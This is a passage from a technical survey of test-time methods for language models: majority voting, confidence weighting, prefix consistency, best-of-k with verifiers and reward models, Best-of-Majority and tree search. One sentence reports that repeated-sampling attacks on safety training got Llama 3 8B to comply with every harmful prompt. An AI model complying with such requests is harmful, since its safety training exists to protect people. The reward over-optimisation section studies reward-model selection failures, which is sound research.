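The headline percentages also depend on what counts as a loss. Bahuguna counts any decrease, so a question that drops from 2% to 0% counts as much as one that drops by 47 points. On these figures, voting is still the better choice for someone who cares only about the total score, though the evidence from Qwen is weak. Qwen's accuracy on the 151 held-out questions was 31.8% with or without voting, so all of its average gain came from the 47 questions used to form the hypotheses. Llama's single attempts were barely more accurate than guessing, which would score 25%, so its frequent losses are unsurprising, and Bahuguna treats Qwen as the better evidence.

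Bahuguna tried to extend the study to three reasoning models through commercial services but could not. One was unavailable, and the other two often or always hit the token limits the budget allowed before answering.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

Voting works less well when wrong attempts agree, and reasoning makes them agree more often. Althoubi tested this by running Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with and without a reasoning chain. Each model's weights were the same in both modes, so differences in training or size cannot explain the result. Both models were part of the study described earlier, which covered 74,944 attempts on five benchmarks.

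The study measures agreement among errors with a collision index. For a problem with n wrong attempts, of which $n_a$ gave the particular wrong answer a, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

This index is the probability that two wrong attempts, picked at random, give the same answer. If five attempts are wrong and three of them answer 12, one 15 and one 20, the index is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3. It is 1 if all wrong attempts agree and 0 if they all differ. Althoubi averages it over the problems with at least two wrong attempts.

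The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks), by a median of 0.133. The table gives the results for the 8B model. Its last two columns show the share of problems in what Althoubi calls the danger zone, where fewer than half of the attempts were correct. AMC is another US mathematics contest, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with ten options.

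| Benchmark | Collision index, reasoning on | Collision index, reasoning off | Danger zone, reasoning on | Danger zone, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.509 | 0.379 | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| AIME | 0.263 | 0.141 | 17.0% | 79.8% |
| AMC | 0.253 | 0.218 | 6.0% | 30.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.771 | 0.650 | 33.9% | 47.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.748 | 0.601 | 15.0% | 21.4% |

On the open-ended mathematics benchmarks, reasoning also cut the number of distinct answers roughly in half. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave 339 different answers with reasoning on and 522 with it off. On multiple-choice questions, the model used the same options in both modes, but with reasoning on it concentrated its errors on fewer of them.

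A model makes fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so the two averages cover different problems. On MATH-500, the 8B model had at least two wrong attempts on 25 problems with reasoning and 117 without. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only the problems where both modes had at least two errors. Reasoning still raised the index in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems, by a median of 0.124. However, several of the individual differences are too uncertain to be convincing on their own, and the evidence comes from only two sets of weights.

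The danger zone also shrinks, from 36.9% of problems to 13.6% on average over the ten comparisons, a factor of about 2.7. Outside it, voting lost a problem that the model mostly got right in at most 0.2% of cases. Reasoning thus makes errors harder to outvote, but on far fewer problems. The two effects roughly cancel, which is why voting removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500 for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

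It is less clear whether concentrated errors make voting less effective inside the danger zone. Among danger-zone problems with at least one correct attempt, voting rescued 9.8% for the reasoning models in the full study and 14.4% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.10), because the reasoning models had few such problems.

### Weighting votes by confidence

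If attempts came with a reliable confidence score, a vote could count the trustworthy ones more heavily and return a correct answer that lacks the most votes. Weighted voting returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

where $w_i$ is the score of attempt i, for example the probability that the model assigned to its answer. Researchers disagree about whether this helps.

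Althoubi tested seven methods of weighting votes on eight models and five benchmarks, a total of 280 combinations. Six methods used one signal each, such as the length of the reasoning or the probability of the answer, and the seventh combined all six in a trained formula. The signals all came from the eight attempts already made, so they required no extra tokens. After correction for the number of tests, no combination was significantly better than plain voting. Before correction, five looked significant, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. Weighted and plain voting returned the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

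Bahuguna's results suggest one reason, which is that a score can show which questions are easy for a model without showing which attempt at a hard question to believe. Bahuguna took 64 new attempts from Qwen2.5-7B at each GPQA question and measured how much more probability the model gave its chosen option than the next best one. Across all questions, this margin exceeded 10 units of log-probability in 82.0% of correct attempts and 76.2% of wrong ones. There was no detectable difference between correct and wrong attempts at the same question. A vote compares only attempts at the same question, so the difference across questions can't help it choose an answer. Even attempts that disagreed with the most common answer typically had odds of about 780 million to one in favor of their chosen option. Bahuguna infers that the model's reasoning had usually fixed the answer before the model wrote it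 down.

Prefix consistency obtains its weights by generating more text. In the version that Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, found most effective on hard problems, the steps are:

1. Sample an attempt and record its answer.
2. Cut the attempt off after 75% of its tokens and have the model write the rest again.
3. If both endings give the same answer, add 1 to that answer's total. If they differ, add 1/8 to each.
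4. Repeat for the other attempts and return the answer with the highest total.

The method relies on correct answers reappearing more often than wrong ones. When the open model GPT-OSS-120B was tested on FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of hard science problems, the second ending reproduced a correct answer 66.0% of the time and a wrong one 22.3% of the time. Iwase and colleagues found that correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones for all five reasoning models on all four benchmarks.

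They also prove that this gap can overcome a wrong mode when a problem has only two possible answers. Let $r_C$ be the rate at which correct answers reappear and $r_W$ the rate for wrong ones. Pairs of endings that disagree add the same amount to both answers, so only the pairs that agree matter. A share $p\,r_C$ of all pairs agree on the correct answer, and $(1-p)\,r_W$ agree on the wrong one. With many attempts, the correct answer therefore wins if

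$$p > \frac{r_W}{r_C+r_W}$$

With the rates above, the threshold is about 0.25, whereas a plain vote needs p above 0.5. The middling problem at p = 0.4 would go from certain failure to certain success. This case is idealized, because real problems have more than two possible answers and a wrong attempt that changes its answer may move to another wrong one. The rate $r_C$ also falls as problems get harder, which narrows the gap on the problems where it would help most.

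Iwase and colleagues found the accuracy at which plain voting levels off, then counted the tokens each method needed to achieve 99% of the improvement from a single attempt to that level. Over the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, prefix consistency needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting. With GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, where plain voting raised accuracy from 33.8% to 50.0%, prefix consistency needed about a twentieth of plain voting's 2.5 million tokens. It helped little where a single attempt was already close to the voting level, and with Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025 it used more tokens than plain voting.

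The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Althoubi tested whether free signals improve accuracy at a fixed eight attempts, while Iwase and colleagues measured how many tokens a method needs to reach a given accuracy when it may generate new text. Where the experiments overlap, they largely agree. Iwase and colleagues also tested free scores based on token probabilities, measuring how often a correct attempt scores higher than a wrong attempt at the same problem (0.5 is chance). The free scores often came out near 0.5 on hard problems, while prefix consistency ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 and did best in 15 of the 20 combinations.

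Prefix consistency adds votes as well as weighting them. The simplest version gives each answer half a point each time it appears in a pair, which amounts to a plain vote over the original and regenerated answers together. Iwase and colleagues report that this version improved accuracy too. Part of the saving may therefore come from the extra votes, since rewriting the last quarter of an attempt takes far fewer tokens than starting a new one. Nobody has yet run prefix consistency on the 280 combinations where the free signals failed.

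A different kind of evidence can also overturn a vote. After a vote among 16 attempts, Ma and Zhang collected eight more answers and replaced the winner only if enough of them agreed on something else. Eight more attempts by the same model changed almost nothing. In another test, the model wrote eight programs, and the researchers ran them and required six to agree. This corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no correct ones. Answers from a more accurate second model corrected up to 9 per 100, but the combination never clearly beat a vote among eight answers from the second model alone.

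### Agreement and error in stronger models

No one has repeated Bahuguna's question-by-question measurement on a leading commercial model. The available studies instead examine how often such models repeatedly give the same wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 participants in a graduate course sampled OpenAI models 50 times per question. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on 77% of the question results, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Its answers were more consistent than those of the smaller gpt-4.1-mini but no more accurate.

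Ding then ran a smaller check on three Claude models from Anthropic, with 48 questions and ten samples each. Opus 4.7, the largest, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6. The two companies' models shared some of their errors. When gpt-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 67% of the time, compared with the 31% expected from how often each model picks each option. Some of the agreement may be superficial, since shuffling the options cut gpt-4.1-mini's voting accuracy from 50% to 29% in a separate test. Ding also warns that some of the questions seem ambiguous or seem to have the wrong answer marked as correct.

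Strong models also repeat the same wrong answers on tasks they mostly get right. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 reworded versions of the same financial questions. In 5.24% of 23,170 observations, the model was wrong but gave the same answer in at least 80% of the versions. According to Bahuguna's summary of the results, these cases made up 60% of all errors. Because the study varied the wording instead of resampling a fixed prompt, this figure does not directly give the modal ceiling for these models. It suggests, however, that most of their remaining errors are systematic, and voting cannot remove systematic errors.

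Voting also helps little when models use tools over several steps. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had four models answer 200 questions that required searching through documents, ten times each. A vote over three runs added 2.0 points for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.5 for GPT-5 and 0.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. Mehta attributes this to early mistakes, such as a wrong search, that commit the rest of the run to a wrong answer. Questions where a model's runs followed nearly the same steps every time accounted for 61% of Claude's errors but 25% of Llama's, which fits Llama's larger gain from voting. Some of these errors may be grading mistakes, since about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong on the hardest questions were correct but worded differently from the reference answer.

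## Best-of-k: choosing among attempts with a checker or reward model

Best-of-k can return a correct answer that would lose a majority vote, but its success depends mostly on how well a verifier or reward model recognizes the correct attempt.

### Accepting the first pass or returning the top score

Most papers call the method best-of-N. With a verifier, a program can accept the first attempt that passes:

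1. Sample one attempt.
2. Run the verifier on it, for example by executing a test suite on the program the model wrote.
3. If the attempt passes, return it and stop.
4. If it fails, sample another, up to a limit of k.

With a reward model, the program samples all k attempts, scores each one and returns the highest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{i \le k} r(x, y_i)$$

Here $r(x, y_i)$ is the score of attempt $y_i$ at problem $x$. A program that accepts the first attempt to pass a checker often needs fewer than $k$ attempts, and it can report failure if none passes. Returning the highest-scoring attempt requires generating all $k$, since a later one might score higher, and this method always produces an answer, even when every attempt is wrong.

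### From trained verifiers to ten thousand attempts

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, applied the top-score procedure to GSM8K, which they created for the purpose. They called their scorer a verifier, but it was a trained model that estimated the probability that a solution was correct, so later papers would call it a reward model. They built it in three steps:

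1. They trained a GPT-3 model on the GSM8K training problems, stopping after two passes because its solutions lost variety with more training.
2. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone.
3. They trained a second model on those labels to predict, after every token, whether the solution would turn out correct.

Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions for each test problem and returned the one with the highest score. A 6-billion-parameter model with this scorer did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model answering once, so choosing among attempts helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. A large model with a small scorer also did much better than a small model with a large scorer. The researchers suspected that the scorer often relied on coarse cues instead of checking solutions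 thoroughly.

Three years later, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, asked how far the attempts themselves could go if something always recognized a correct one. They sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem on mathematics, programming and formal proofs. On SWE-bench Lite, where a model must fix real bugs in software projects, they stopped at 250 to limit the cost. Some of their results:

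| Task and model | One attempt | Coverage with many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| CodeContests (competitive programming), Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| MATH, Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

The best system on SWE-bench Lite at the time solved 43% of the issues in one attempt, so a much weaker model beat it with repeated sampling. But the 56% counts an issue as solved if any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's own tests, and a programmer with a new bug may have no such tests. The MATH figure probably includes lucky guesses, since 10,000 attempts at a question with a small whole number as its answer will often include that number. Brown and colleagues checked 105 correct GSM8K solutions by hand and found valid reasoning in more than 90% of them, but those solutions came from a far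 stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On CodeContests, the Pythia models solved no problem even with 10,000 attempts.

### How many attempts a target takes

All k independent attempts at a problem fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, which is why the chance of at least one correct attempt is $1-(1-p)^k$. Setting this chance equal to a target c and solving for k gives the number of attempts needed:

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

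| Pass rate p | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 |

When p is small, it takes about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one correct attempt. Each attempt adds less to that chance than the one before. With p = 0.1, the first 16 attempts bring the chance to 81%, and it takes 13 more to pass 95%.

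### Why benchmark coverage follows a power law

Coverage over a benchmark is the average of $1-(1-p)^k$ over problems with very different pass rates. Putting the average pass rate into the formula overestimates coverage, as it did for the operations-research problems in the first section, and Bay and Yearick prove that the error always goes in this direction. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, finds the same error using the attempts that Brown and colleagues published. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average, which the formula converts to 96% coverage with ten attempts. Using each problem's own pass rate gives 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

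Brown and colleagues found that coverage rose slowly and regularly over several orders of magnitude of k, close to the curve

$$-\ln(\text{coverage}) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

with constants a and b that depend on the model and the benchmark. Once coverage is high, the left side is roughly the share of problems still unsolved, so that share falls as a power of k. This looks odd next to the formula for one problem, where the chance of failure shrinks by the same factor with every attempt and so falls exponentially.

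Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, resolved the puzzle. After k attempts, the model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k and not those with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with a pass rate under 1/k. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that share is about 1/k, and the exact average is

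$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Ten attempts then leave 9% of problems unsolved and 100 attempts leave 1%. If very hard problems are more common, so that the density of pass rates near zero behaves like $p^{b-1}$ with b below 1, the unsolved share falls as $k^{-b}$. With b = 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes ten times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the unsolved share follows a power law only if pass rates are distributed like this near zero.

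The law also fails where their account predicts it will. In tests of attacks on models' safety training, where "success" means that the model complies with a harmful request, Llama 3 8B complied with every prompt within the permitted number of attempts. Because no prompts had a near-zero success rate, its curve rose faster than any power law. Coverage departs from the law in the other direction when a benchmark includes problems that the model can never solve, because it levels off below 100%.

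Adding a second model gives a limited gain because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the pass rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on the MATH problems. Mixing the two added 1.6 points, compared with the 5 it would have added if their failures were independent.

### What false acceptances do

All these figures assume a verifier that accepts every correct attempt and rejects every wrong one. Suppose instead that it accepts 5% of wrong attempts. In 1,000 attempts at a problem with p = 0.1, it accepts all 100 correct attempts and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 69% of accepted answers are correct. At p = 0.01, it accepts 10 correct attempts and about 50 wrong ones, so 17% of accepted answers are correct.

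Write t for the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts and f for the share of wrong ones. An attempt passes with probability $s = tp + f(1-p)$, and Iyengar shows that the chance of returning a correct answer from up to k attempts is

$$\frac{tp}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^k\right)$$

The bracket is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and it approaches 1 as k grows. The fraction in front is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it does not depend on k. More attempts therefore make the program more likely to return an answer, but they don't make that answer more likely to be correct. The table compares a perfect verifier with one that has t = 1 and f = 0.05.

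| Attempts | p = 0.1, perfect verifier | p = 0.1, 5% false acceptance | p = 0.01, perfect verifier | p = 0.01, 5% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 16 | 81% | 63% | 15% | 11% |
| 29 | 95% | 68% | 25% | 14% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 69% | 63% | 17% |

How accurate a verifier must be therefore depends on how hard the problem is. When f is about equal to p, roughly half of the accepted answers are wrong. For 95% of accepted answers to be right at p = 0.01, the verifier can accept at most about one in 1,900 wrong attempts.

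When the model has no chance of solving a problem (p = 0), more attempts make the program more likely to return a wrong answer as verified when it should report failure. The verifier with 5% false acceptance passes at least one of 16 wrong attempts 56% of the time, and at least one of 100 wrong attempts 99.4% of the time. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) describes the same danger with reward models on prompts where good answers are rare.

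Checking each answer several times would solve the problem if the errors were independent. Two checks would cut a 5% false acceptance rate to 0.25%, and accepted answers at p = 0.1 would be right 98% of the time. In practice, a wrong answer that passes once tends to pass again. In Iyengar's analysis of eight language models judging MATH-500 solutions, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the judges. Replacing one verdict with a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and that of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, which left the final accuracy almost unchanged. On GPQA, where wrong answers were less persuasive, nine verdicts cut their acceptance by a quarter and raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 attempts per problem.

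False rejections matter most when attempts are few. Iyengar found that an agent fixed 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, another set of software issues, with a single attempt at each. Discarding attempts that a language model rated below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them. With 16 attempts, a strict filter was the better choice.

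### Formal proofs and code

Proof checkers come closest to a perfect verifier. A checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic, so f is zero. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) uses this kind of checker as its example of an "oracle verifier". Any accepted proof can be returned without comparing attempts by style or popularity, so accuracy equals coverage. Brown and colleagues sampled Lean proofs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 130 competition problems. With enough attempts, Llama outperformed a single attempt by GPT-4o, a much stronger model at the time.

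Test suites can also check code, but they cover only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass. Iyengar estimated how often this happens on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, by counting programs that passed the original tests but failed a larger set. The false acceptance rate rose with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 17 models. A likely reason is that weak models' wrong programs fail at once, while strong models' mistakes show up only in unusual cases. At a false acceptance rate of 31%, an accepted answer to a problem with p = 0.1 would be right only 26% of the time. Tests that are adequate for one model may therefore be too weak for a stronger one.

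Tests also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. On CodeContests, they found that some solutions the benchmark lists as correct failed its tests for 35 of 122 problems, partly because some problems allow several valid outputs but the tests expect a particular one. Tests are still far better than the alternatives available for most written answers. Iyengar ran 80,403 CodeContests programs and found that the public tests rarely accepted wrong ones.

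Mathematics problems with only a final answer have no such check, unless someone already knows the answer. Comparing final answers also misses faulty reasoning that reaches the correct answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that accuracy graded by hand was lower than the automatic score at every number of attempts tested, and that the gap grew with the difficulty of the benchmark.

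### Reward over-optimisation

A reward model's score depends partly on whether the attempt is correct and partly on the reward model's own error. Picking the highest of k scores favours correct attempts, but also attempts whose error is large and positive. As k grows, the winning score rises, and accuracy falls if wrong attempts are more common than correct ones at those high scores. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

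In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy improved up to 400 attempts per problem and then declined, which they attributed to wrong solutions that happened to score highly. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a 2023 study found that this rise and fall is common in best-of-N sampling.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when the fall occurs. The method succeeds if the highest-scoring correct attempt beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of n draws from such a curve lies near

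$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

The mean contributes a fixed amount, while the contribution of the spread grows with n. If correct attempts have the higher mean but wrong attempts have the wider spread, the correct ones win at small n and the wrong ones eventually overtake them. Setting the two maxima equal gives the rough number of draws, $n^*$, at which this happens:

$$\ln n^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

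For example, suppose correct attempts score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong attempts score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.4. With four draws from each group, the best correct score is around 2.7 and the best wrong score around 2.3. The two are equal at about 23 draws from each group, and at 1,000 draws the best wrong score is higher, at about 5.2 compared with 4.7. The formula does not account for how many attempts fall in each group, so wrong attempts catch up sooner if they are in the majority.

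Whether a second attempt helps depends on something else, namely how often a random correct attempt outscores a random wrong one. Call this probability w. With two attempts, the method succeeds if both are correct, or if one is correct and outscores the other, so the gain over a single attempt is

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)w - p = p(1-p)(2w-1)$$

which is positive exactly when w exceeds one half. Combining the start of the curve with its end gives four patterns:

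| Random correct attempt usually outscores a wrong one | Attempts that dominate the highest scores | Accuracy as k grows |
|---|---|---|
| yes | correct | rises |
| yes | wrong | rises, then falls |
| no | correct | falls, then rises |
| no | wrong | falls |

Yano and colleagues tested this on the attempts published by Brown and colleagues, which cover 2,878 problem-model pairs. They scored the attempts with six highly ranked reward models. Correct attempts scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong attempts often varied more, and this combination can make accuracy rise and then fall as more attempts are sampled. They also tested a stopping rule that doesn't need to know which attempts are correct. It fits two bell curves to the scores during sampling and stops once the estimated turning point has passed. With the reward model most prone to over-optimisation, the rule raised accuracy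 and used fewer attempts on the problems where more sampling hurt, but it did not raise accuracy on the others.

Accuracy does not always fall as k grows. In *OptScale*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-k with a scorer trained specifically on mathematical steps, using a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to generate the attempts. Going from 8 to 64 attempts lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 94.0% on MATH-500, a loss of four problems, and raised it from 70% to 80% on AIME 2024, a gain of three. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that accuracy stops improving at a small k if the model generating the attempts is strong but keeps rising if it is weak, because a weak model needs more attempts to produce a correct one.

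### Best-of-k compared with voting

The *OptScale* experiments also put the same attempts to a vote. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three models.

| Model | Attempts | MATH-500, vote | MATH-500, best-of-k | AIME 2024, vote | AIME 2024, best-of-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8 | 93.4 | 94.8 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64 | 93.4 | 94.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
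| QwQ-32B | 8 | 95.2 | 94.6 | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 60 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 70.0 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 58.6 | 63.6 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64 | 60.8 | 68.8 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

Best-of-k beat the vote except with QwQ-32B on MATH-500, where the vote led by three problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points and the differences there are uncertain. The 8-point gain for Llama on MATH-500 is better evidence because it amounts to 40 problems.

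Other scorers have done much worse. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 attempts on MATH, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried several ways of selecting an answer, including a general-purpose reward model, a plain vote and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores, but the largest gain in accuracy from any of them was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Iyengar found that the same scorer can be good on one benchmark and poor on another. Picking the attempt scored highest by Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers, gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, against about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge. A small set of problems with known answers is enough to find out which selector suits a task, and Iyengar recommends running such a pilot first.

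### Best-of-Majority

Voting and scoring fail for different reasons, so several researchers have combined them. Cobbe and colleagues used the scores as a filter and then held a vote. With 100 attempts, the best result came from letting the top three to five vote, and with 3,200 attempts from letting the top 30 vote. Di, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Majority*, reverse the order and use the vote as the filter. They study tasks where a program may submit several answers and succeeds if any of them is correct. Writing m for the number of submissions, the procedure is:

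1. Sample k attempts and group those with equivalent final answers.
2. Discard every answer whose share of the attempts is below a threshold.
3. Score the remaining answers with the reward model.
4. Submit the m answers with the highest scores.

The filter guards against a reward model that is accurate on average but badly wrong about rare answers. Suppose the reward model's average squared error over the language model's attempts is $\varepsilon^2$. An answer that the language model gives with probability $q$ contributes $q$ times its squared error to that average, so the error on it can be as large as $\varepsilon/\sqrt{q}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and scores between 0 and 1, the score of an answer with probability 0.25 can be off by at most 0.2. The score of an answer with probability 0.01 can be off by 1, so a wrong answer can receive a perfect score. Sampling more attempts brings in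 more of these rare answers, and best-of-k favors those with inflated scores.

Di and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss of best-of-k, compared with always submitting the correct answer, grows with the number of attempts as $\varepsilon\sqrt{k/m}$, up to a maximum. Voting can fail at any k, even with a perfect reward model, on problems where several wrong answers are each more common than the correct one. The loss of Best-of-Majority is about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{pm}$ plus the reward model's error on the correct answer, provided that k is a large enough multiple of 1/p. This loss does not grow with k, and no method can guarantee a smaller one, apart from logarithmic factors.

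In these experiments, Qwen3-4B made 500 attempts at each MATH-500 problem, and a 7-billion-parameter maths reward model scored each attempt. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | 1 answer submitted | 3 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-k | 83.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| Most common answers | 86.4 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| Best-of-Majority, threshold 0.5% | 86.8 | 89.6 | 90.2 |
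| Best-of-Majority, threshold 1.5% | 87.4 | 89.4 | 89.8 |

Best-of-Majority beats the better of the two older methods by at most one point, or five problems, and Di and colleagues compared the thresholds on the same 500 problems. The AIME results are more persuasive. As k rose from 100 to 2,000, best-of-k tended to get worse and voting stayed low, while Best-of-Majority held roughly steady and led both from 200 attempts on.

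The theory sets the threshold at three quarters of the probability of the correct answer, which nobody knows in advance, so in practice the threshold is a guess. If it is too high, the method discards the correct answer. With a threshold of 1.5% and 500 attempts, an answer must appear at least eight times to be kept, so the method cannot recover a correct answer that appears only once, whereas a sound verifier can.

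## Tree search: branching and pruning during generation

Self-consistency and best-of-k compare attempts only after the model has finished them, so an attempt that goes wrong in its first line still uses all its tokens. Tree search can drop such an attempt early and use the tokens it would have taken on better ones.

### The tree and the four choices

The root of the tree is the problem statement. Every other node is a partial solution, made up of the problem and the steps written so far, and each edge adds one step. A path from the root to a finished answer is one attempt. If two attempts share their first three steps, the model writes those steps only once. A single chain of thought is a tree with one path, while self-consistency and best-of-k produce k paths that separate at the root.

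*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes four choices required to build such a search: the size of a step, how the model proposes next steps, how to score partial solutions, and which search rule to follow.

A step should be small enough for the model to produce several different versions of it, and large enough for an evaluator to judge whether it helps. A single token is usually too small to judge, and a whole book is usually too large to vary. Yao and colleagues used one equation per step in the Game of 24, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24 using each of four given numbers once. They used one word per step in crosswords and a short plan in a writing task. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that smaller steps give closer guidance but create more branches and require more computation. They also describe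 methods in which every node is a complete solution and every edge is a rewrite of it.

A program can propose next steps by sampling the model several times from the same partial solution or by prompting it once for a list. Separate samples work well for long steps such as paragraphs, which rarely come out the same twice. A list is better for short steps, because the model has its earlier proposals in context and can avoid repeating them.

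The model or another scorer can rate each partial solution separately, or the model can compare several and vote for the most promising. Yao and colleagues used votes for the writing task, where a plan is hard to judge except by comparison with another.

The search rule decides which partial solution to extend next and when to give up on one.

### Beam search and depth-first search

Beam search goes through the tree level by level and keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, b, at each level:

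1. Start with the problem as the only partial solution.
2. Have the model propose several next steps for each partial solution it has kept.
3. Score all the extended solutions.
4. Keep the b best and discard the others.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the solutions are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

Yao and colleagues call this breadth-first search, but textbook breadth-first search discards nothing. With eight candidates at every step and five steps, a full tree has 32,768 complete paths, while beam search with b = 5 scores only 168 partial solutions. However, beam search never returns to a solution it has discarded, so it cannot recover the correct path once that path falls out of the top five. According to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), some variants narrow the beam as they go, and others use more of the budget on steps where errors are likely.

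Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can and goes back when the path fails:

1. Have the model propose several next steps and sort them by score.
2. Move to the best one and repeat.
3. If a partial solution scores below a threshold, abandon it along with everything that would have followed from it.
4. Go back to the previous partial solution and try its next-best step.
5. Stop at a complete solution or at a limit on the number of steps.

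Yao and colleagues used this rule on 20 crosswords, each with five words across and five down. After GPT-4 filled in a word, it judged for each remaining clue whether any word could still fit the letters on the board. If it found a clue impossible, the search removed the word and tried another. The search stopped after 100 steps and returned the board with the most words filled in. They then switched off parts of the method to see what each contributed:

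| Method | Correct letters | Correct words | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Depth-first search | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Same, if one could pick the best board visited | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
| Same, without abandoning bad boards | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Same, without going back | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

Backtracking mattered most, which makes sense in a puzzle where one wrong word blocks five others. Pruning helped on average but also discarded good boards. For example, GPT-4 took the obsolete word "agend" for a misspelling. Without pruning, the search reached the correct board on four puzzles, including three that the pruned search could not solve in 100 steps, but it returned the correct board as its answer on only one of the four.

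### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search acts on a partial solution's score at once. Monte Carlo tree search keeps a running record for each step and revises its estimate as more results come in. It comes from computer Go, where it later became a core part of the program AlphaGo. In Go the tree has to allow for an opponent's replies, but in reasoning the model chooses every step, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, explain. Each round of the search has four phases:

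1. **Select.** Start at the root and keep moving to the next step with the highest selection score, until reaching the edge of the tree built so far.
2. **Expand.** Have the language model propose new steps there and add them to the tree.
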